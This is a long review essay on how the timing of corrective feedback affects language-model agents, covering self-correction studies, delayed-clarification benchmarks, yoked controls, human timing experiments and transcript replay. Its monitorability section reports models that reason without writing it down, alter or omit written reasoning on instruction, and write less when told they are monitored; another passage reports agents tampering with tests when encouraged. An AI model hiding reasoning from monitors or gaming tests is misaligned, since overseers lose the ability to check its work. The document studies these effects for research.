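A language model receives text with labels that separate the user's words from the model's own earlier output. These labels can affect whether the model corrects a mistake, even when every other word is the same. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by planting errors in answers to mathematics problems and presenting the faulty text either as the model's own unfinished answer or as part of the user's message. In the simplest example, a model may let the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 stand in its own answer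 but correct it when it comes from a user.

Tsui measures the gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

A model's blind spot is the proportional drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own output rather than made by the user. The average was 64.5 per cent across 14 non-reasoning models, which answer without first writing out extended reasoning. A fall in accuracy from 80 per cent to 28.4 per cent, for example, is a blind spot of that size. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap, since the models could correct the same errors when they came from a user. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent.

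Tsui attributes the problem to training examples, which seldom show a model correcting itself partway through an answer. Training one small model further on 5,306 texts, most of them containing such corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent.

Reasoning models have little or no blind spot. With errors planted in school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B reached the right answer 91.6 per cent of the time when the error was presented as its own and 88.9 per cent when it was presented as the user's. Qwen3 models, which can work with or without written reasoning, show the blind spot when reasoning is off. The reasoning models Tsui tested date from 2025, but current leading models also reason before they answer, so the 64.5 per cent figure probably overstates their blind spot.

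It also overstates how much changing the label would help with natural mistakes. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. For an agent that fails half the time, catching that share would add roughly 2 to 5 percentage points to its success rate, provided the agent spoiled no correct work. Even a gain that small could matter in a timing experiment, where the effect may be only a few points.

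The risk is greatest when a model corrects itself. During the run, the model reads the mistake as its own output, but a reviewer in a new session usually receives the transcript as a user's message. An experimenter can remove this difference by running both correctors in new sessions and giving each the same prefix as a document from the user.

A new session also removes the conversation that led to the work. Song tested how this affects review by planting five errors in each of 30 Korean-language pieces, which included programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed them under four conditions. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a review finds more of the planted errors and raises fewer false alarms.

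| Review | What the reviewer saw | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same session, one review | Full history | 27.1 |
| Same session, second review | Full history and the first review | 21.7 |
| New session with the request | Original request and finished piece | 23.8 |
| New session | Finished piece only | 28.6 |

Only the new session's advantage over a second review in the same session held up across repeated runs. Song found no reliable advantage over a single review in the same session. An earlier version of the work had claimed one, but Song later excluded a run because 92 per cent of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm that the model had produced them. The new-session score varied from 23.7 to 37.2 between runs.

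Language complicates the result that did hold up, because the same-session reviewers wrote in Korean and the new-session reviewers in English. Writing in English may have helped the model reason, but it may also have lowered the model's score, because the scoring program compared its findings with Korean descriptions of the errors. The two new-session conditions make a cleaner comparison, since both reviews were in English and only one included the original request. The reviewer scored 4.8 points lower with the request than without it, although the gap could still be chance (p = 0.057). An experimenter who gives one corrector more of the task text therefore cannot assume that the extra text will help or even be harmless.

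### Reasoning that neither corrector can read

All these controls apply only to what the generator writes down. Monitors that use a language model typically read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening.

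One of them is the need to write reasoning down. AISI measured how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems of about 6 minutes at most. If an agent can do that much reasoning without writing it down, the decisive mistake may never appear in the transcript.

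Models are also getting better at controlling their written reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its written reasoning in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found that recent models can leave out specified content more reliably than earlier ones, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The models in both sets of tests were told to do this, so the results do not show how often it happens in ordinary use.

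Hidden reasoning need not bias a comparison between two outside correctors, because neither can read it. But both may miss mistakes that a fuller record would have exposed, and a timing effect measured on an agent that explains itself at length may not hold for one that writes little. The comparison is less fair when the generator corrects its own work live and a different model corrects it afterward. The generator may be able to use calculations it never wrote down, which the other model cannot get from any transcript.

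Live monitoring can also change the record. GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote down much less of its reasoning when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring that reasoning. If only the live arm includes this warning, the live corrector may have less to read than the late one, even though both receive everything the agent wrote up to step 12. The experimenter can avoid this by telling the agent the same thing about monitoring in every arm and starting both arms from a single recorded prefix.

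## Fixing the feedback and changing only when it arrives

If a corrector writes new feedback for each delivery time, the wording changes along with the timing. To isolate the effect of timing, an experimenter can write the feedback once and deliver the same text at different points in otherwise identical runs. In the refund case, the note might read, "The compensation policy changed at the start of this month. Customers now get 10 per cent for a late parcel." Separate runs would receive it at steps 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36, and another would receive it after step 40, when the agent has finished but can still cancel and reissue its refunds.

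Two more conditions provide reference points for the results. Runs without the note show how often the agent succeeds unaided, and runs that include it in the original request show how much the information can help. If those two success rates are equal, the note provides no benefit that late delivery could reduce, and the experiment can detect only whether late delivery does harm.

The experiment has to measure the agent's success, not opinions about good timing. *FLUID* (2026), a study of spoken guidance for practical tasks, varied only when 79 instructor remarks were delivered, using six moments for each. Three researchers rated how appropriate each moment was. This separates timing from content, but the ratings do not measure whether the person receiving the guidance would have done better.

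### Missing information at five points in a run

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, ran the experiment with missing information instead of criticism. Each of their 84 task descriptions lacked the goal (such as the file format the user wants), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or threshold) or background context. The tasks came from MCP-Atlas, which tests short sequences of tool use, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of software repairs. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on all three sets, and DeepSeek V3.2 only on MCP-Atlas.

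Each model worked under seven conditions, with three attempts at each, for 6,048 runs in total. It received the full description at the start, never received the missing item, or received it 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the way through the expected run. To find the expected length B, the experimenters averaged the number of actions the model took when it had the full description. For a fraction f, the message arrived at action

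max(1, ⌊B × f⌋),

where the brackets mean rounding down. If B is 40, as it might be for the refund agent, the five deliveries fall at steps 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36. The message looked like an afterthought from the user, typically opening with "By the way".

The experimenters also disabled the agent's tool for asking questions. Otherwise the timing of the feedback would have depended on whether the agent noticed that information was missing, which varied greatly between models. In 300 separate office sessions where the models could ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent, Claude in 23 per cent and Gemini in none, although the instructions warned all three that information might be missing.

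The score, pass@3, is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeds. A case is one model working on one task.

| When the missing item arrives | MCP-Atlas, goal (18 cases) | MCP-Atlas, input (28 cases) | SWE-Bench Pro, goal (21 cases) | SWE-Bench Pro, constraint (31 cases) | SWE-Bench Pro, input (24 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
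| 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal helps nearly as much 10 per cent of the way through a task as at the start, but no longer helps by 70 per cent. In one task, the user wanted a spreadsheet file but the agents assumed another format. A message at 10 per cent corrected them immediately, while at 50 per cent two of three models had to discard several actions. Information about inputs helps less at the start, but its benefit declines more slowly, perhaps because agents can find a data source by exploring.

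The headline result, the steep loss for goals, comes from 18 cases on one benchmark and does not appear on the others. On SWE-Bench Pro, goal information given at 70 per cent still raises the score from 0.46 to 0.81, almost as much as having it from the start. On TheAgentCompany, the agents solved only 20 per cent of the goal tasks even with the full description and 12 per cent without it, so timing could make little difference.

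In short tasks, messages scheduled for different points can also arrive at the same action. In a six-action task, the 10 and 30 per cent messages both arrive at action 1. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks have an expected length of one action, so all five messages arrive together. This overlap makes timing look less important than it is.

### Is late information worse than none?

The SWE-Bench Pro scores that Gulati and colleagues report contradict the claim in their abstract that deferring any type of clarification past the middle of a run makes performance worse than never clarifying. Constraint information delivered 90 per cent of the way through a run gives a score of 0.68, against 0.56 without it, and every other late delivery on that benchmark also scores higher than never clarifying.

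Across all the benchmarks and kinds of information, the experiment has 22 scores for delivery at 70 or 90 per cent. Twelve are above the score for never clarifying, four equal it and six are below. The largest shortfall, 0.20, is equivalent to one case out of five. The next largest, for inputs on MCP-Atlas at 90 per cent, is equivalent to about two cases out of 28. In the body of the paper, Gulati and colleagues find no support for the idea that late constraint information does harm.

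The evidence that late information helps is also weak. The constraint advantage of 0.12 is about four cases out of 31, and no clarification delivered after 30 per cent did significantly better than never clarifying. Early delivery looks better on these tasks, but the experiment is too small to show whether late delivery helps slightly or not at all.

Gulati and colleagues argue that the timing patterns depend on the task rather than the model, citing correlations of 0.78 to 0.87 between the models' scores on TheAgentCompany. But timing hardly mattered on that benchmark, and the scores would correlate just as well if the same tasks were easy for all the models.

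Late feedback more clearly increases wasted work. On TheAgentCompany, the share of actions before the message that had no counterpart in the fully informed runs rose from zero when the message arrived 10 per cent of the way through to 21.7 per cent when it arrived 90 per cent of the way through. This is an upper limit on the waste, since an agent can learn something useful while exploring in the wrong direction.

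### The commitment bound

To explain why the value fades at different rates, Gulati and colleagues propose a limit on what late information can be worth. Let V(t) be the improvement from receiving a missing item at step t, compared with never receiving it. Let C(t), the commitment, be the fraction of the agent's actions up to step t that depend on that item. Then

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

If half of the actions so far rest on a guess about the item, the item retains at most half of its original value because, the argument goes, the agent cannot undo those actions. Commitment to a wrong goal should build up quickly, since a goal shapes almost everything the agent does, while commitment to a wrong input should grow more gradually, since an input affects only the steps that use the data.

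The bound counts actions, which works only if they matter about equally and nobody can reverse them. In the refund case, six of the agent's 36 actions by step 36 are refunds that depend on the policy, so C is one sixth and up to five sixths of the note's value could remain. If the payments are final, the agent can still use the note to correct the e-mail but not to recover the €60, and the note's real value is far lower. If the agent can cancel the payments, it might recover everything, which is more than the bound allows.

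Gulati and colleagues did not measure C separately, so their results barely test the bound. The results could contradict it only where information was worth more during the run than at the start, which happened in several places. The largest reversals are on SWE-Bench Pro, where, for example, input information adds 0.37 when delivered at 10 per cent but only 0.20 when included in the original description. Gulati and colleagues attribute these reversals to small samples and to a separate message being more noticeable than the same fact in a long request. If prominence matters, the cleanest comparison would also deliver the "By the way" message before the first action.

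### What else changes with the delivery time

An agent that receives its note at step 36 of a 40-step limit has four steps left for repairs, while one that receives it at step 12 has 28. Experimenters can remove this difference by giving every run the same allowance after delivery. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with programming agents. It saved each run at nine points and continued it from each one with and without a change to the task, allowing every continuation up to a million tokens.

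Some agents still did worse when the change came late. The share of tasks that survived the change was 20 percentage points lower at the last three timings than at the first three for GPT-6 Astra and 15 points lower for Claude Fable 5.1, but 2 points higher for Kimi-K2.6. A shrinking budget cannot explain the losses, but when the change came late, the agents also had longer histories and more existing work to protect. The timing results pool 12 kinds of change, only one of which was corrective feedback.

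An interruption can also affect the outcome, whatever the message contains. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compares a visible warning with a silent version of the same intervention. Removing the text helped the small model Qwen-3-8B, which the warning seems to have distracted, but hurt GLM-4.7. A timing experiment can control for this by delivering a neutral message of similar length at each point.

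*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of harmful advice on an agent writing a program. After each failed attempt, the agent received either a neutral note or encouragement to tamper with the tests. The encouragement raised rule-breaking by 3.3 points after the first failure and 9.4 after the fifth. Both groups received a message at the same moment, so the interruption alone cannot explain either increase. The margins of error overlap, however, so it is uncertain whether the effect grows with delay.

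The wording of the message can make a late correction look more harmful than it is. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) paused models partway through their reasoning on mathematics and programming problems and inserted a correction to the problem itself, in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* Accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent when the correction came late, and in most of the new errors the model had not accepted the correction. Adding a short line of guidance removed the loss on the two easier mathematics sets and reduced it on the harder problems.

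A fixed percentage of a run can also fall at different stages of the task. One refund agent might have paid three customers by the halfway point while another is still reading the orders. *DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 181 web tasks, instead delivers new instructions at milestones, such as when the agent has seen the results of its first flight search. On average, agents reached the first milestone 56.8 per cent of the way through their runs, with a standard deviation of 28.5 points. On a typical task, the milestone came 36 points later for the slowest agent than for the fastest.

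In the refund case, a suitable milestone would be "the agent has read a compensation policy but has not yet paid anyone". Milestones create problems because a model has to judge when the agent reaches one, and some agents never do. For example, an agent that pays without reading any policy would never receive the note. Zhang and colleagues count undelivered instructions as failures. This suits a benchmark, but in a timing experiment it would mix missed deliveries with poor use of feedback, so an experimenter should report the two separately.

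### Splitting one instruction across a conversation

Experiments can also vary only when information arrives by spreading a request over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, a simulated user first asks how long someone needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then reveals in later messages how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt. The model can reply after every message.

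The experimenters tested 15 models on six kinds of task. On average, performance was 39 per cent lower when the pieces of the instruction were spread over a conversation than when the models received the original instruction. To check whether splitting had lost information or made the wording awkward, the experimenters also put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. The models kept 95.1 per cent of their original performance with this list, so those two problems explain little of the drop.

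Another condition comes close to after-the-fact delivery. When the split conversation was over, the user repeated all the pieces in one last message and the model tried again. GPT-4o scored 59.1 in the split conversation, 76.6 after the repetition and 90.9 with the single list. GPT-4o-mini scored 50.4, 66.5 and 84.4. Repeating everything at the end recovered about half the loss. The remaining loss suggests that a model uses complete information less well when that information comes after a conversation full of premature answers. The true effect may be larger, because the model had several chances to answer in the conversation and only one with the list.

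The loss was mostly in reliability. A model's best results on a given instruction fell by 16 per cent on average, while the gap between its best and worst results more than doubled. This is a reason for caution about pass@3, which gives full credit for one success in three attempts and so does not change if late information reduces three successes to one.

Newer models still lose performance in split conversations. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33 per cent, down from 39. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured losses of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5. Training may remove much of the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that largely closes the gap by teaching models from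 their own answers to complete instructions.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's earlier replies cause the loss in scores. They replayed the user's messages but replaced each earlier reply with "Acknowledged". Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, far less than the full loss. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change corrected 51 per cent of the failures but made 15 per cent of the successes fail, so the earlier replies had helped in some conversations and misled the model in others.

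If the model cannot start work between messages, the loss may disappear. In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents the same final requirements either directly or through a series of messages that repeated, split or revised them. The agents saw every message before writing any code. They succeeded 78.8 per cent of the time with direct requirements and 78.7 per cent with the message series. Outcomes were less stable than these averages suggest, since 35 of 100 direct successes had at least one failure among the alternative versions, though chance variation between runs could explain part of this.

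Gradual delivery can even help when each message prompts new work. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies the same three-way comparison to questions that require a document search. With a keyword search, spreading the pieces over several messages scored 5.2 points higher than listing them together, because the model searched again after each message. Without search, spreading them out scored 1.5 points lower. Zhang and colleagues ran an agent experiment with equal step limits, comparing requirements that arrived during the task with requirements given at the start. Results with the later requirements were better in 32 per cent of comparisons, worse in 28 per cent and unchanged in the rest.

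### Holding back a critique

All of these experiments deliver facts or requirements that the generator lacked. A critique is different because it responds to work the generator has already done, so nobody can write it before the run begins. The held-back feedback arm adapts the method by taking the critique from a live corrector and delaying it. In the refund case, the procedure would be:

1. Run the agent to step 12 and save its history and the state of the simulated shop.
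2. Show the prefix to the corrector and store the critique it writes.
3. Continue one copy of the run with the critique delivered immediately.
4. Continue another copy without it until the agent finishes, and score the result. Then deliver the stored critique, let the agent revise its work and score it again.

The fourth step also provides the no-feedback condition, since the first score comes before the agent has seen any feedback. By running several continuations from each saved state, an experimenter can separate the effect of timing from the agent's random variation.

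The critique must make sense whether it arrives during the run or after it. "The search at step 12 returned an old policy" works at either time, but "the search you just ran returned an old policy" is misleading after step 40. Some critiques will no longer fit the finished work, for example if the agent found the new policy by itself at step 15. The experimenter should still deliver these and count the results, because dropping them would leave only the runs where waiting didn't make the critique obsolete.

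Late delivery also gives the agent a second look at its work, which may help even if the critique is useless. To test for this, an experimenter can give another copy of the finished run only a neutral request to check everything again. If that copy improves as much as the one given the critique, the benefit came from the second look.

No published study appears to have included an arm that holds critiques back until the model has finished. Huang and colleagues deliver corrective feedback from saved states, but always before the agent has finished. Laban and colleagues deliver a message after the conversation, but it repeats the user's requirements and does not criticise the model's answer. In the experiment by Gulati and colleagues, the latest message arrives 90 per cent of the way through the expected run.

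An experimenter who cannot save and copy a run can randomise instead. In a simulated shop, Sawarni and colleagues tossed a virtual coin at each tool call to decide whether a reviewing model, GPT-6 Luna, would check the call before it ran. From 2,280 runs, they estimated the effect of reviewing one call, both when later calls were still reviewed at random and when no later calls were reviewed. With GPT-5 nano as the agent, review helped both when the agent read records and when it changed them. With Claude Haiku 5.5, review made almost no difference to reading overall but helped when the agent looked up account details.

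The reviewer made a new judgement at every call, so these results show where a review is useful, but not how delivering the same feedback at a different time changes its effect. An experiment could test this without copying runs by having the corrector write its critique at step 12 of every run and randomly choosing whether the agent receives it then, at the end or never. Each run would supply only one of the three outcomes, so this design would need many more runs than one that copies runs to detect the same effect.

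## Yoked controls and timing experiments with people

Psychologists cannot save an animal's or a person's state and run the same task again, so they compare different subjects. In a yoked control, they pair two subjects, and the first subject's behaviour determines what happens to both. If a rat presses a lever and receives food, its partner receives food at the same moment, whatever the partner is doing. Both get the same events at the same times, but only the first controls them.

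An experimenter would yoke two refund agents by having a live corrector watch one and send its notes to both at the same steps. If the second agent did as well as the first, the notes would have worked as general advice. If it did worse, the first agent would have benefited from getting notes that responded to its own work. Transcript replay is a related design because it also feeds a new run events from an earlier run.

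Researchers use yoking with people to test help that adapts to the learner. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement*, a trial of a learning game, describes pairs in which one player gets help suited to their own needs and the other gets the same help. The contrast weakens if both players need the same thing. That could easily happen in the refund case, where a note written for an agent that opened the old policy would suit any other agent that made the same mistake.

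### Kittens on a carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known yoked experiment in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs on a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked while the other rode, and a mechanism moved the rider in step with the walker so that both saw much the same things. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a surface with an apparent drop on one side. The kittens that had walked could tell the shallow side from the drop, but those that had ridden showed no sign of telling them apart. Held and Hein concluded that animals need to move themselves to learn to guide their movements by sight.

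Other researchers had trouble repeating the result, and control may not have been the only difference, since a kitten with nothing to do may stop paying attention. In 1988, Walk and colleagues raced toy cars on a track to interest kittens that could not walk, and these kittens did learn to tell the two sides apart.

### Church's objection

Yoked experiments can also go wrong in how they assign control. In 1958 Joseph Brady described "executive" monkeys that had to keep pressing a lever to prevent electric shocks to themselves and a partner. The executives developed ulcers and their partners did not, which seemed to show that responsibility is stressful. But Brady had picked the monkeys that pressed the lever most readily to be executives, so the two groups differed from the start.

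Random assignment would have removed that flaw. But in 1964 the psychologist Russell Church showed that individual differences can bias a yoked comparison even with random assignment. Suppose half of a group of learners gain 2 points from every hint and the other half gain nothing, regardless of when a hint arrives or who asked for it. Those who benefit ask for six hints, and the rest ask for two. An experimenter randomly picks some learners to choose their own hints and yokes each of the others to one of them.

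| Learner | Gain per hint | Hints requested | Gain when choosing | Average gain when yoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 2 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| Unresponsive | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Both groups receive four hints on average, but the learners who choose gain 6 points and the yoked learners gain 4. Control appears to be worth 2 points when, by construction, it is worth nothing. The learners who choose get many hints exactly when hints help them, while a responsive learner in the yoked group may have a partner who asks for only two. If s is a learner's gain per hint and n is the number of hints that learner would request, the bias is

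mean(s × n) − mean(s) × mean(n),

which is the covariance of s and n. A larger sample estimates this number more precisely but does not shrink it. The bias can also run the other way. If the responsive learners needed only two hints and the others asked for six, choosing would appear to cost 2 points.

Psychologists have disagreed about how much this matters, and some consider the flaw impossible to repair. One way to avoid it is to use each subject as its own partner. Hein and colleagues did this in 1970 by letting kittens see with one eye while they walked and with the other while they were being carried. The kittens later passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking and failed it with the other.

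An experimenter with a language model can go further and copy the whole agent. This removes lasting differences between partners but not differences due to chance. Two copies of the refund agent can start from the same state and still open different policies at step 12. The corrector's notes then fit the copy it is watching, and the yoked copy may receive a warning about a mistake it never made. This mismatch helps a shop learn whether a corrector directs its notes well, but it confounds a study of timing. The held-back feedback arm avoids the problem because every note stays with its own run.

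### A learner that only watches

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a machine version of the carousel experiment. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The experiment paired two neural networks with the same design. The active network played Atari video games and learned from the results. The passive network learned from the same data in the same order but never played during training.

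Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn well from data that had been enough for the active network. The two would have chosen different actions in more than 75 per cent of the situations that the active network encountered. Ostrovski and colleagues favour an explanation based on the actions that the active network seldom takes. If the active network overrates one of these actions, it tries the action, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. A passive network that overrates the same action cannot try it, so the data may never correct the error.

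They then removed the differences between the partners by training one network and copying it. They froze the original and let it go on playing while the copy learned from those games. The copy began as a skilled player, identical to the original, but its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. When 10 to 20 per cent of a passive network's data came from its own play, the gap between the partners narrowed substantially, and at 50 per cent it disappeared.

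The experiment varies control but not timing, and its networks update their parameters as they learn. An agent that reads a note at step 12 does not update its parameters, so the same collapse need not occur there. The result is more relevant to training correctors. A corrector trained only on recordings of another corrector's work might overrate interventions that the other rarely tried, and it would have no way to test them.

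### Labels before, during and after a headline

The simplest experiments on timing itself use corrections prepared in advance. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, used a one-word correction, "true" or "false". In two experiments with 2,683 participants in total, people read 18 true and 18 false news headlines and rated the accuracy of each from 1 to 4. The label appeared immediately before the headline, alongside it, or immediately after the participant had rated it. A control group saw no labels. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without labels.

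| When the label appeared | Change in misclassified headlines after a week, compared with no label |
|---|---|
| Before | 6.6% more in the first experiment, 5.7% fewer in the second |
| During | 8.6% fewer |
| After | 25.3% fewer |

Labels shown after people rated a headline worked best overall, but most of their advantage over labels shown alongside the headline came from true headlines. People were more willing to believe a true headline a week later if the word "true" had followed their own rating. For false headlines, labels shown afterwards reduced belief no more reliably than labels shown alongside.

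Brashier and colleagues think that a late label works as feedback, because people who have just judged a headline find out whether they were right, and any surprise makes the answer easier to remember. But this means the groups differed in more than the timing of the label. Only the late and control groups made their first ratings unaided, since the early group had already seen the answer and the simultaneous group could see it while rating. The early and late labels also appeared on their own screen, while the simultaneous label shared one with the headline. The design therefore cannot separate the effect of the label's timing from the effect of making the effort to judge first, and people who scroll past headlines without judging them might gain less from a late label.

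The outcome was also memory after a week, a demanding test for a one-word correction. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* followed people for two weeks after warnings about false political headlines and found that the benefit was brief.

### Advice before or after a diagnosis

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with advice from an AI system. Eleven of them saw the advice together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the advice. The person is the generator and the AI is the corrector. The system worked from the image alone, so its advice was identical in both groups, and the second group comes close to a held-back feedback arm.

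After receiving late advice, the eight radiologists revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and only about 5 per cent of those that conflicted with the AI's. Early advice had more influence. When the AI marked a finding as present, 71 per cent of diagnoses in the early group agreed, compared with 65 per cent in the late group.

A cut-off in the software gives better evidence of that influence. The AI flagged a finding in red once its confidence reached 60 per cent, so findings just above and just below the cut-off differed little except for the flag. With early advice, radiologists reported 20 per cent of the findings just below the cut-off and 48 per cent of those just above it. With late advice, the figures were 25 and 40 per cent. The flag seems to have influenced the early group more than the AI's confidence justified.

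This barely changed accuracy, which was 91 per cent with early advice and 90 per cent with late advice. The AI alone scored 94 per cent. On findings where radiologists seldom disagree, the early group did better when the AI was right (96 per cent against 94) and worse when it was wrong (62 against 66). Early advice therefore increased both the benefit of correct advice and the harm from wrong advice. Earlier experiments with laypeople, which Fogliato and colleagues review, also had mixed results on whether a provisional answer helps. One found slightly better predictions, another found no difference, and a third found less reliance on wrong advice.

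The experiment is small, and the accuracy differences could be due to chance. The conditions also differed in more than timing, because the early group could use the red flags to decide where to look, while the late group had to reopen a finished case. No animal's treatment depended on the answers, and the radiologists had only one image per animal and no medical history, so they may have worked less carefully than usual.

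### Correcting a translation as it forms

Translators compared live and after-the-fact correction of machine output before language-model agents existed. In both methods, a person corrects the machine. In post-editing, the machine translates a whole sentence before the translator corrects it. In interactive translation, the translator accepts or overrules the machine's suggestions from left to right, and the machine recalculates the rest of the sentence after each change.

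Green, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation*, recruited 16 professional translators for each of two language pairs and had each of them use both post-editing and interactive translation. A French-to-English sentence took 46.0 seconds with post-editing and 54.6 with interactive translation, which was 18.7 per cent slower. Interactive translation was 22.1 per cent slower for English to German. Independent raters slightly preferred the interactive versions in English. According to the abstract, interactive translation gave better quality for both language pairs, but the difference for German was not significant.

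The two modes differed in many ways besides timing. Every translator had done post-editing at work, but none had used the interactive mode before. The interactive mode also gave translators more information, through menus of alternative words and phrases, and used more compute, because the machine ran a new search after every edit. Green and colleagues did limit pauses to three minutes in both modes, which earlier work had not done.

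Later results favour the interactive mode more. Sanchis Trilles, Alabau and colleagues (2014), in *Interactive translation prediction versus conventional post-editing in practice*, tested nine professionals and concluded that the interactive mode can be as fast as post-editing, even with little training, and takes fewer keystrokes. Briva-Iglesias (2025), in *Human-centered, augmented machine translation*, followed 11 professionals for two weeks as they translated from English to Spanish with a modern system. In the interactive mode they were significantly more productive, and their translations were more fluent and equally accurate.

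Briva-Iglesias's review describes a first direct comparison, in 2009, in which post-editing was 39 per cent faster. He attributes many of the early results to slow software and poor predictions, and notes that translators needed time to get used to the interactive mode. The 2009 and 2025 systems took corrections in the same order but differed in how well they used each one to improve the rest of the sentence. A live correction saves little work if the generator cannot make those improvements.

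### Memory, fatigue and other human limits

Only the translators were correcting a machine. The readers and radiologists received feedback, so their results are about how a generator uses it. A human generator differs from a language model in ways that affect timing.

Memory is the clearest difference between people and agents here. The late labels did well because people remembered them better a week later. A note to an agent stays in its context word for word until the software shortens or summarises that context, so the agent doesn't need to be surprised to remember it. The readers also hadn't acted on a headline before they saw its label, whereas the refund agent may have made six payments before it is corrected. The headline experiment is a poor reason to expect agents to benefit from late feedback, though it might apply to agents that store lessons between tasks.

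The radiologists' reluctance to revise more closely resembles the behavior of the reasoning models that rejected late corrections when Wu, Miroyan and colleagues interrupted them. The causes may differ, though. People dislike reversing a decision, and returning to a finished case takes mental effort, while a model is continuing a text that already contains its answer. An experimenter can present a model's draft to it as somebody else's work, but can't do the same with a diagnosis that the radiologist made a minute ago.

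Fatigue mainly affects human correctors. A person who has followed a case for 40 steps is more tired at the end than at step 12, so their late corrections reflect both timing and fatigue. The experimenter can separate these effects by giving the finished case to someone who has just started work. A model that begins every review in a new session does not tire, so it has no direct counterpart to the decline in vigilance that Anthropic measured in its testers. But if the same session continues from case to case, the growing context may affect later reviews, which could look just like fatigue in the results.

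Practice causes a similar problem. Green's translators usually became faster during the experiment, so the order of the two modes had to be random. They also saw each sentence in only one mode, because translating it once would have made the second attempt easier. Comparisons between people therefore include all the differences between them, such as speed. The fastest radiologist averaged just over a minute per image and the slowest more than six. A model with fixed parameters can be given the same case in every arm without earlier attempts affecting later ones.

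## Replaying a transcript and intervening at a chosen step

Transcript replay uses the stored record of an earlier run to reconstruct an agent's situation partway through a task. Experimenters need this reconstruction to give the agent the same case twice, whereas they can just repeat a single question.

### The procedure

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, present SymTrace, a replay system for teams of language-model agents that share a task. The same procedure works for a single agent:

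1. Record the original run. Store every request to the model or to a tool with its result, in order, along with the task, the starting state and the software settings.
2. Restart the agent's software from that starting state.
3. Intercept each request that the software makes and compare it with the recorded request at the same position.
4. If the two match, return the recorded result without calling the model or the tool. If they differ, abandon the replay and report the first difference.
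5. At the chosen step t, stop returning recorded results and apply the correction.
6. Let the agent continue live to the end, then score the outcome.
7. Repeat the replay k times, because the live part can turn out differently each time.

If the chosen step is step 12 of the refund case, the software uses the recorded action at each of the first 11 steps and doesn't call the model until step 12. If the experimenter reran the early steps live, the agent might act differently and never open the old policy, which would leave no mistake to correct.

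The correction can be a replacement action, as in Canale and Soulis's simulated shop, or guidance added to the model's request, as in SymTrace. A replacement action always takes effect, but an agent can ignore guidance.

### The placebo replay

A corrected run may succeed for reasons other than the correction. Suppose the refund agent has a 40 per cent chance of success from step 12 even after opening the old policy, because it sometimes finds the new one later. The experimenter chose the recorded run because it happened to fail. If the experimenter restores step 12 and adds a useless correction, about 40 per cent of the replays will succeed anyway, and the correction will seem to have caused those successes.

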